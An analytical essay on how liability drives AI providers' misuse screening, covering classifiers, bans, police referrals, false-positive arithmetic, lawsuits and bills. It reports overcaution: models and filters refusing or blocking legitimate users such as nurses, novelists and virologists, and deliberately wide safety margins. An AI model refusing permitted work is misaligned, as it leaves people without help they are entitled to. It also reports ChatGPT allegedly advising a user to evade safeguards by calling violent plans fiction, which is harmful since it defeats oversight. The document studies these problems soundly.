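# Who bears the false positives when liability drives AI misuse screening

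## What is AI misuse screening, and what counts as a false positive?

AI misuse screening means checking users, requests or outputs for signs of harmful use and acting on what turns up. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both screen for misuse including child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. A false negative, or miss, is misuse that gets through. A false positive, or wrongful flag, is a legitimate user or request that the provider treats as misuse. For example, a provider might refuse to answer a nurse's question about a poison, or close a novelist's account over a fictional murder plot.

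When screening misses misuse, the victims suffer, and lawsuits, bills and government orders increasingly hold the provider responsible as well. A wrongful flag mostly harms the person flagged. Whether this imbalance leads providers to block too much depends first on how the screening works and what counts as an error.

### From account to action

Screening starts with the account. Anthropic asks some users for an original, physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It rejects scans, mobile driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. OpenAI also sometimes asks for government ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says it allows no exceptions. An honest person without an accepted ID can therefore fail screening before sending a prompt. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when it screens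 requests to its Opus models, as part of an effort to block fewer legitimate requests.

A classifier, which is a smaller model, then scores requests and outputs for signs of harm. Anthropic's classifiers are prompted or specially trained versions of Claude. According to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several can run at once, each checking for a different type of violation. To detect known images of child abuse, Anthropic uses a simpler tool that compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with a database.

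Running a strong model over every message would be expensive, so engineers often use a cheaper filter to select which messages it checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system like this for Google's models. A probe, which is a very small detector attached to the main model's internal workings, scores every message. Only messages that score between two cut-offs, where the result is uncertain, go to a full language model for a second check.

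On Anthropic's Fable models, these filters run on every request and check memory, files and web search results as well as the user's own words. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that content the user never typed can trigger a block. The main model may also refuse a request itself. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes this kind of refusal, which gives the user a written reply, from a block by the surrounding system, which may produce an error message or nothing.

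Human review is the third stage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read a flagged conversation in context, look at the user's behaviour over time, and then dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. Some actions happen without human review, such as the automatic switch to another model in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI's European transparency report for 2024 described manual review as typical for account closures, while an automated system tracked violations and sent warnings.

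### What each consequence costs

The mildest action is a delay. When developers build OpenAI's models into their own products through its API (a programming interface), the company may hold back a reply while it runs extra checks. A stronger action is fallback, which means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A Fable user whose request falls back sees a notice, gets an answer from an Opus model, and stays on Opus until they switch back. This is a small loss for an everyday question, but someone who chose the stronger model because the weaker one can't do the job loses most of the product's value. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those its biology filter stops.

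A refusal leaves the user without an answer. Rephrasing the request may work, but it takes time, and a person with a deadline may go without.

Suspensions and bans are more serious because they can cut users off from their past work as well as from future access. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but may restrict what they can take, depending on the alleged violation. It can also put a whole organisation on hold while an individual member's account remains in good standing. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes similar measures for developers. When OpenAI has high confidence that one of a developer's users broke the rules, it blocks the identifier attached to that user, and it currently cannot unblock a single identifier. If an organisation's requests keep scoring as high-risk, usually for seven days after a warning, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. Misreading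 one customer's message can therefore affect people who never sent it.

The most severe step is a report to outside authorities. Reports of child sexual abuse material go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*). Anthropic sent 15,079 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). A report may contain information about the user as well as the material, and OpenAI notes that NCMEC forwards these reports to law enforcement. For violence, OpenAI contacts the police directly when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

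A Florida case shows what can follow a referral. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his former girlfriend. Federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and police arrested him (凤凰网, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026). He posted $100,000 bail and reportedly lost his job at an investment bank (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026). He then pleaded guilty to three felony charges and received eight years' probation. The case was not a false positive, but the arrest and bail came before any plea, and an innocent person whom police misjudged on the same kind of evidence could face both.

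### Why a very accurate filter can be wrong nearly every time

We need four terms to describe how often screening errs. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate requests or users that the screening flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. The *base rate* is how common real misuse is among everything screened. The *threshold* is the estimated probability of misuse above which the provider acts. When misuse is rare, precision can be very low even if the false positive rate is low, though people often take a low false positive rate to mean high precision.

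Suppose a provider screens 100 million conversations, of which 100, or one in a million, are misuse. Its filter catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million | 99,999,900 |

The filter makes 99 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so its precision is about 0.1%. Roughly a thousand people get a wrongful flag for each real case. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false positive rate *f*:

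precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching more misuse barely changes the share of flags that are correct, since even a perfect catch rate would add only one correct flag. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the flags to be correct.

The same arithmetic shows why a second check helps. About one in a thousand of the roughly 100,000 flagged conversations is misuse, compared with one in a million of all conversations. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would leave 98 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, a precision near 50%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because different filters tend to flag the same harmless text, and a tired reviewer sometimes makes the same mistake. Still, it matters a great deal whether a provider acts on the first flag or waits for the second.

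A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate users. Only a better filter can catch more misuse while flagging fewer legitimate users. A provider can also set different thresholds for different actions. OpenAI, for example, starts with a delay and blocks an individual user only for high-confidence violations.

The share of a model's refusals that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs, includes a trial in which several language models received 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences, so 61% of its refusals were correct on a test set that was half harmful. If one sequence in a thousand were harmful and the model behaved the same way, fewer than 1 refusal in 600 would be correct. The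 37% false positive rate is more useful for predicting results outside the trial, but it too depends on how closely the benign sequences resemble what real users send.

### Three things that go by one name

The first kind of false positive is a plain mistake by the classifier. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, which covers an older model, tells developers that filters meant for weapons of mass destruction can react to Base64 text (a common way of encoding data), identifiers generated by version-control software, and long, complicated instructions. These have nothing to do with weapons, but they resemble the disguises people use to get past a filter. *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, may describe another example. A recruiter in the security industry reports being banned for "cyber abuse" after pasting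 in CVs from people who test companies' defences for a living, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the cause.

The safety margin, by contrast, is a band of probably benign requests that a provider deliberately blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and that the company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. OpenAI's planned limits on what teenagers can learn about firearms follow similar reasoning and apply even when a question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). But OpenAI has to predict who is under 18, so an adult it mistakes for a teenager would be subject to an error of the first kind as well as the deliberate caution.

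Some rules are too broad even when the filter applies them correctly. OpenAI is restricting detail about past mass attacks regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A historian of terrorism can therefore be denied that detail even when the filter works as intended and nobody doubts her motives. Fable's rule for virology and toxicology is similarly broad. Anthropic regards this work as dual-use, meaning that it could serve a cure or a weapon, and sends requests about it to a weaker model even when the user is a working scientist.

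Companies do not count all three kinds of block the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. That definition includes blocks in the safety margin but excludes the virologist's blocked request, because the company put virology in scope. A provider could thus report a falling false positive rate while still blocking the virologist as often as before. Any account of who bears the burden of screening has to count her, because she is a legitimate user whom the system treats as a possible attacker. The three kinds of block also need different remedies. Better training data can fix a classifier's mistake, but narrowing the safety margin lets more misuse through, and the virologist needs either a different rule or a way to prove who she is.

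### Why the count is so poor

People can complain about a wrongful flag only if they notice it, which isn't always possible. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, users could not see its safeguards on the development of advanced language models. The company later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Even a visible sanction may come with little explanation. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, another forum post, a software developer can only guess that the cause was a moderation bot he had built, whose instructions specified what to delete.

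Others complain without success or give up. In the thread *Account Deactivated*, a user had read that appeals were failing without explanation, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed in reply that a known issue had led to some incorrect deactivations. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, one subscriber wanted only to export his work and find a more reliable service. Posts like these come from people angry enough to write them, so they show that such cases arise but are little help in estimating how many there are. Complaint figures also leave out users who quietly move to a competitor.

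The best public numbers are on appeals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals, or 3.5% of the bans, and reversed 42,000, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither the 11% nor the 0.4% is an error rate. If all bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million would have been wrong, but people who appeal are not a random sample. A spammer with hundreds of accounts presumably doesn't appeal, and some innocent users don't either. The total also includes bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, which have little to do with misuse. According to figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company reversed only about 4% of appeals in the second half of 2024. The rise since then could mean more wrongful bans or fairer reviews, and the totals aren't enough to tell which.

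Even less information is published about reports to the authorities. OpenAI may file several reports to NCMEC about the same user, so its totals do not show how many people it reported. It gave a figure of 200 police referrals without a baseline or breakdown, and its first regular report is due in early 2027. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks in 2026 without publishing a threshold for either.

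Providers could do much better than this with data they already hold. Where misuse is as rare as one in a million, nearly every flag is wrong, so the share of all conversations that a filter flags is close to its false positive rate. Anthropic charges for early blocks only in the categories where it says its false positive rates are lowest, so it evidently keeps some such measure, but it does not give the rates.

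## Does the law require AI providers to screen for misuse?

The law mostly does not require AI providers to screen for misuse. No general law in the United States, Canada or the European Union requires a provider to search ordinary conversations for signs of a planned crime. Some statutes require safeguards against particular dangers, such as suicide, and a few require providers to report what they already know. The rest of the pressure to screen comes from lawsuits and bills that would make providers pay for harm after it happens. Providers could then choose how to reduce those payments, including by screening more strictly.

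### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The most prominent lawsuits concern a user whom OpenAI's screening caught. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint that Bond described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and Van Rootselaar opened another. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. The B.C. government (2026) says another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the attack.

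When the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company had said it considered alerting the police. Seven suits followed in federal court in San Francisco in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more there in September. On 21 September, British Columbia's government announced its own suit in the same court. Premier David Eby said OpenAI was to blame for the September suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

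The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. They allege that its reviewers saw a credible threat in the flagged conversations and urged management to call the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that management refused. The September complaints add that the public relations team overruled the reviewers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has tested any of these claims.

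The families also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product. According to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), they claim that the model GPT-4o accepted and elaborated on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. A provider could answer that complaint by changing how its model replies, without reporting anyone. The negligence claim, which concerns the step from human review to a police report, bears more directly on screening. If it succeeds, providers will have a reason to refer cases they now close, even if they flag no more conversations than they do now. They will also have a reason to check more carefully that banned users do not return.

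OpenAI's own screening supplied much of the evidence against it. Niki Sharma, who was the province's attorney general when it sued, stressed that the conversations were alarming enough to trigger an internal review. If OpenAI had not screened them, the plaintiffs would find it harder to argue that it knew of the danger, though they could still argue that it should have screened. A rule that holds providers responsible only for what they know might therefore discourage them from looking for misuse.

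In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). That argument doesn't address whether the company owed anyone a warning. The province, which is also suing OpenAI, could struggle even without a dispute over venue. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee says the province's legal theory is new and the obstacles are real.

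On 3 December a federal judge ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her order concerned secrecy and did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. She also found that the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. The Act could still cover a chatbot in another case, but a user who objects to a provider's disclosure can't count on it.

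According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones had already reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If so, providers have a reason to distrust users who say they are writing fiction, which harms novelists who are telling the truth.

### Florida's cases

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court in June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for a harm whether or not it was careless. The complaint's examples include the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, users' suicides and minors' addiction to OpenAI's chatbot.

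Uthmeier mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's dangers. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* counts four claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices. A company could address some of these with franker warnings, without extra screening. But Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reports that the state also wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. To comply, OpenAI would need some way to tell which users are under 13.

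In a private federal suit that deals more directly with the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make over Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI staff had reviewed the conversations. A woman whose husband died in the Florida attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Separately, Uthmeier has been conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida shooting since April.

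More such suits are likely. Bond reports that before the September filings, NPR had counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks Florida's complaint probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow.

### Bills that would widen liability

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would let injured people and state and federal attorneys general sue AI developers. A developer would have to pay if the claimant showed that it had failed to take reasonable care over the system's design or warnings. The claimant could also rely on strict liability, under which the developer would have to pay even if it had taken all possible care. This would require showing that the system was defective and unreasonably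 dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The bill does not mention screening, but it could still encourage providers to screen. A plaintiff who claims that a design was careless must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, and a stricter filter is an obvious alternative to propose. A court could consider whether a filter that turns away thousands of honest users is reasonable, but the bill does not require it to.

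The bill also has no safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields a firm from liability if it takes specified steps. A court may consider a developer's compliance with safety regulations and still find the product defective. Breaking a regulation automatically makes the product defective as to the risk that the regulation addresses. A cautious developer would therefore have reason to do more than the regulations require. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

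On 30 September a bipartisan group of senators pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when people misuse them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to fight harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. So far their demand has not become law.

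Florida's attorney general also wants criminal penalties. In September, he proposed holding companies responsible for crimes their chatbots help commit, arguing that "the company that built it is not a bystander" (MLex, *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says*, 2026). The proposal would cover firms that own, control or distribute an AI product. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension from the state (WUWF, 2026). WUWF also reports that legislators will not consider a bill before March unless someone calls a special session.

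According to The Capitolist (2026), Uthmeier's office has not published the full text or specified the most important detail, which is what a company must have known or intended. If prosecutors had to prove that a company knowingly helped a criminal, an ordinary failure to detect misuse would carry little criminal risk. If they only had to show that the AI's output helped the criminal, almost any such failure could lead to a prosecution, and a provider would have far more reason to refuse doubtful requests.

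New Jersey's bill A5607 would expressly open chatbot providers to product liability claims and add rules on content and data privacy. A state Assembly committee approved it on 19 October and sent it to the appropriations committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. EPIC, a privacy group, has an interest in the outcome because it helped develop the model bill that supporters describe as the basis for A5607.

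New York's bill S7263 would make a business liable if its chatbot gave substantive advice that a person needs a licence to give, in fields such as medicine and law. According to PPC Land (2026), a disclaimer would not protect the business, but developers who license their models to others would be exempt. A clinic that ran a chatbot would therefore face a liability risk that the model's developer would not. The clinic's simplest protection would be to have the chatbot refuse medical questions, including harmless ones. As of February 2026, the bill was on the Senate's floor calendar and still needed votes in both chambers and the governor's signature.

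### Statutes that order safeguards

California's SB 243, already law, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue. Oregon's SB 1546, passed in 2026, is similar.

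These statutes do require a kind of screening, because an operator can't refer suicidal users to help without some way to identify them. But the screening is meant to find people at risk, and it leads to a referral rather than a ban. A novelist flagged by mistake gets an unwanted hotline number and keeps her account, so a cautious threshold does much less damage than it would if the operator banned the users it flagged.

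Canada's Bill C-34 would be broader. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the bill at first reading, the earliest stage in Parliament. Chatbot operators above a certain size would have to reduce the risk that their systems communicate harmful content, such as material that incites violence, or encourage acts that could cause death or serious injury. They would also need emergency measures for crises. Fines could reach 5% of worldwide revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater.

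These duties concern what the chatbot produces more than what its users plan. Operators would have to reduce harmful output, which they could do by training the model, filtering its answers or restricting users. A new Digital Safety Commission would judge whether their measures were adequate.

Under the bill, when a user reports harmful content, the operator would have to assess the report within 24 hours and later disclose how it handled it. The duties Torys lists do not include reporting users to the police. "Emergency measures" might come to include calling the police in some cases, but much of the detail depends on regulations that have not been written yet.

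### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable when a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable uses, which can include some misuse.

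If a chatbot helped an attacker, the victim could therefore argue that a missing safeguard was a defect. The attacker's guilt would not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The victim would still have to prove the defect and that it contributed to the harm, though courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume some facts in difficult cases. The directive also excludes pure information from its definition of a product. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a chatbot's bad advice is information or a malfunction, and no court has yet had to decide.

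A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presumed that a provider's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's rules.

### What a wrongly flagged user could claim

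Almost all these measures compensate people harmed by an AI system's output or a provider's silence. As far as their published texts and summaries show, none has a clause specifically for users whom a provider wrongly refuses, bans or reports.

| Measure | Status | Does it order screening? | Remedy for a wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Untested claims | No, but a win would make silence costly | None |
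| Florida's suit | Untested claims | No general duty; some orders sought would require age checks | None |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | No | No specific clause, but harm includes lost money and reputation |
| Florida's crime proposal | No full text published | Unclear | Unclear |
| New Jersey A5607 | Bill, in committee since October 2026 | Sets content rules | None in EPIC's summary |
| New York S7263 | Bill, on the Senate calendar in February 2026 | No, but makes some advice costly | None |
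| California SB 243 and Oregon SB 1546 | Law | Only for users at risk of suicide or self-harm | None |
| Canada's C-34 | Bill, at first reading in June 2026 | Requires less harmful output, by means still to be settled | None in Torys' summary |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law, applies from 9 December 2026 | No | None for lost access or reputation |

The AI LEAD Act might unintentionally help some of these users. It defines an AI system broadly enough that a misuse classifier seems to qualify, and it defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". Someone who lost a job after a mistaken police report could try to sue over a defective classifier, and the bill would stop providers from using their terms of service to waive that right. The user would still have to show that a defect, rather than a police officer's judgement, caused the loss. Someone who lost only an afternoon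 because the AI refused a question would have little to claim.

European product liability rules cover lost personal data, so a banned user might have an argument if a faulty system destroyed their files. The rules do not cover lost access, lost income or a damaged reputation on their own. Elsewhere, a wrongly banned user would have to rely on general law, such as contract, where the provider's terms usually give it wide freedom to close accounts.

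### Should providers have to report dangerous users?

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to make companies report violent threats. According to Bond, he objects that the only people now looking at the safety systems are those who make money from the product. The B.C. government has asked for national standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns. The Tumbler Ridge allegations strengthen both arguments because, if reviewers did ask management to call the police, a company that nobody outside could check decided not to.

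A duty of care would be broader, requiring companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm without necessarily reporting anyone. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should impose such a duty to protect minors, and should make companies test their chatbots and publish the results. Its main argument is that firms can abandon voluntary promises. It notes that large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

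The group also begins with the case of Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that faced claims over teenagers' suicides and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Damages from a lawsuit do little for families if the company can't pay, and they come too late to prevent the harm. This is a good argument for testing products before release but a weaker one for monitoring adults, since the group's proposal concerns minors and would not by itself require reporting anyone to the police.

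Opponents worry most about forced monitoring. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist wrote *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* before C-34 appeared, when some people wanted to extend an earlier bill to chatbots. That bill exempted private messages and did not require platforms to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for child abuse material. Geist argues that a chatbot conversation has no audience and so deserves the same privacy as an email or a search query. He recalls that critics of a 2021 government plan for monitoring and rapid police reports said it could encourage over-reporting of lawful speech. He would start instead with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

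Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects on free speech grounds. He told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and he worries that very strict regulation would make chatbots less useful to people who need them. That loss of usefulness matters here because people in distress may talk about violence without planning any, and they may stop talking if they expect a police visit.

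Geist's objection is strong against a duty to search, but the largest providers already scan conversations, so rejecting a new law would not make those conversations private. OpenAI has also changed its referral rules without a new law. A law can require reports without requiring searches. American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but the statute does not require them to look for it. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The Act also rules out any general duty to monitor. How far the Act applies to private conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

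The rules for reporting child abuse images are a poor model for reporting threats, however. A provider can often match an image to a known file, but it has to guess whether an angry or frightened person will act. Real attackers are so rare that most people near the threshold for a report will be harmless. The American rules on child abuse images also shield providers from most lawsuits over the reports they make. If legislators copied that protection for reports of violence, and penalised only the failure to report, a provider in doubt would have little legal reason to hold back. A law setting the threshold British Columbia wants would have to specify how credible and imminent a threat must be, and what happens when a provider reports someone whose conduct doesn't meet it.

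## Why would liability make a provider flag too many people?

Liability makes a provider flag too many people when the provider pays for a larger share of the harm from misuse than it receives of the benefit from legitimate use. When a provider blocks an honest user, it loses some revenue at most, while the user loses the full value of the answer. If the provider must also pay in full for every attack it misses, it will block requests that are worth allowing. It will allow requests it ought to block if it pays for only a small share of the harm.

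### Where the threshold falls

Take a request that has probability *p* of being misuse. If it is misuse, answering it does harm *H*. If it is legitimate, answering it is worth *B* to the user and anyone else who gains. Allowing the request costs society *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore better when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The provider makes a different comparison. It captures only a share β of the benefit, mostly as revenue, and pays only a share λ of the harm, through damages, settlements and legal fees. It gains by blocking when

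*p* > β*B* / (β*B* + λ*H*)

If λ equals β, the shares cancel and the two thresholds are the same. The provider over-screens exactly when λ is greater than β and under-screens when λ is smaller.

For example, suppose a legitimate answer is worth $20, misuse does $2 million of harm, and the provider captures a quarter of the benefit.

| | Blocks when the chance of misuse is above |
|---|---|
| Best for society | about 1 in 100,000 |
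| Provider that pays for all the harm (λ = 1) | about 1 in 400,000 |
| Provider that pays for a quarter (λ = 0.25) | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Provider that pays for a tenth (λ = 0.1) | about 1 in 40,000 |

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of being misuse. About five will be misuse and would do $10 million of harm in total. The rest are worth about $20 million, so society should allow all million requests. But a provider that has to pay for all the harm would save $10 million in damages by blocking them and lose only $5 million in revenue. It therefore blocks them all, which leaves society $10 million worse off.

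A provider that pays for a tenth of the harm makes the opposite mistake and allows too many requests. If the chance of misuse is 1 in 50,000, a million requests include about 20 that would together do $40 million of harm, twice what the legitimate ones are worth. The provider would pay $4 million in damages if it allowed all the requests and lose $5 million in revenue if it blocked them, so it allows them.

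These figures are invented, and outsiders can't observe either share for a real provider. λ can exceed 1 when an attacker could easily have used another company's model. Blocking him then prevents little harm, but the provider that answered him may still have to pay for all the harm he does. Bad press has a similar effect, since newspapers cover a killer the screening missed more than a nurse who got no answer. But λ is low when victims never learn that AI played a part.

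λ is also low for the very worst harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If an engineered pandemic did $10 trillion of damage, a provider with $200 billion could cover at most 2% of it. Liability alone would therefore lead to too little screening for pandemics, and is more likely to cause over-screening for harms that a company can afford to pay for and that victims can trace to it, such as a shooting. If a provider screens biology questions very strictly, fear of damages is probably not the main reason.

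### Which customers a provider blocks first

The provider's threshold depends on how much revenue it would lose by blocking a request, so it has reason to block less profitable customers at a lower risk of misuse. Suppose two people send requests that are each worth $20 to them, but one request earns the provider $5 and the other earns it $1. If the provider pays for all the harm, it blocks the first request when the chance of misuse is above about 1 in 400,000, and the second when it is above about 1 in 2 million. If both requests carry a risk of 1 in a million, the provider answers the first person and blocks the second, even though the requests are equally useful to them.

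Unequal treatment can occur even if the classifier's estimates are exactly right, so that one in a million of the requests it rates at one in a million is misuse, because the inequality comes from how the provider uses the score. The provider doesn't need to calculate what each customer is worth. It could set stricter rules for free accounts than for business ones. Banks have dropped low-revenue customers for similar reasons, which is part of what people mean by de-risking.

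A provider's incentive to block depends on how a customer pays as well as how much. An extra request from a subscriber on a flat monthly fee uses computing power but brings in no revenue, so blocking it saves the provider money unless the user gets annoyed enough to cancel. A developer who pays by use normally has more protection, because the provider loses a sale with each block. Where Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks, it doesn't lose that sale, and only the risk of losing future business discourages it from blocking too much.

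The two shares are likely to be furthest apart for reports to the police. Suppose a mistaken report costs an innocent person $10,000 in legal fees, lost work and distress, and costs the provider a $50 subscription. If a correct report prevents $2 million of harm, the provider should report people whose chance of attacking someone is above about 1 in 200. A provider that pays for all the harm would gain by reporting anyone whose chance is above about 1 in 40,000. Even if it paid for only a tenth of the harm, its threshold would be about 1 in 4,000.

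OpenAI's 200 or so police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that it isn't behaving this way. It may have expected to pay little for staying silent, or it may care about factors the arithmetic leaves out, such as staff time and its users' trust. A large award in the Tumbler Ridge cases would raise the amount it expects to pay.

### Why users can't simply pay for lighter screening

The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani made the basic argument about internet companies in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (2002). His example is a company that hosts a customer's photographs for a flat fee. Each photograph is worth 200 to the customer. One in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph that stays up leads to a penalty of 1,000. The company can use either of two filters, which both cost 20 per photograph. Filter A removes half of the infringing photographs and no legal ones. Filter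 B removes 60% of the infringing photographs, but also a tenth of the legal ones.

| | Average value per photograph if the customer runs the site and pays the penalties | Average cost per photograph to a host that pays the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 |
| Filter A | 120 | 70 |
| Filter B | 110 | 60 |

A customer who ran her own site would choose filter A, but the host chooses filter B because it loses nothing when the filter removes a legal photograph.

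In principle the customer could pay the host to use filter A. The switch would cost the host 10 per photograph and be worth 20 to the customer, so any price in between would benefit both. Hamdani explains that this deal seldom happens, partly because the customer sees only individual removals, and sometimes not even those, rather than the rule behind them. Microsoft's Hotmail blocked some outgoing messages for months before its users found out. A promise to filter lightly would also look bad in court the next time the host missed something. An AI provider that advertised relaxed screening would have the same problem, since victims' families could quote the advertisement.

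A university's network is an extreme case, because students don't pay for it separately and the university earns almost nothing from any particular use. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale over students' use of its network to share music through Napster, and Yale immediately blocked the service. In a survey of fifty universities, 34% had also blocked it. After the press took an interest, universities began refusing the music industry's requests, citing academic freedom. The episode shows that an institution with little to lose from blocking can react very quickly to a lawsuit, and that publicity can make institutions more willing to resist. It doesn't show that Yale over-screened, since much of what students shared on Napster did infringe copyright.

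### Collateral censorship

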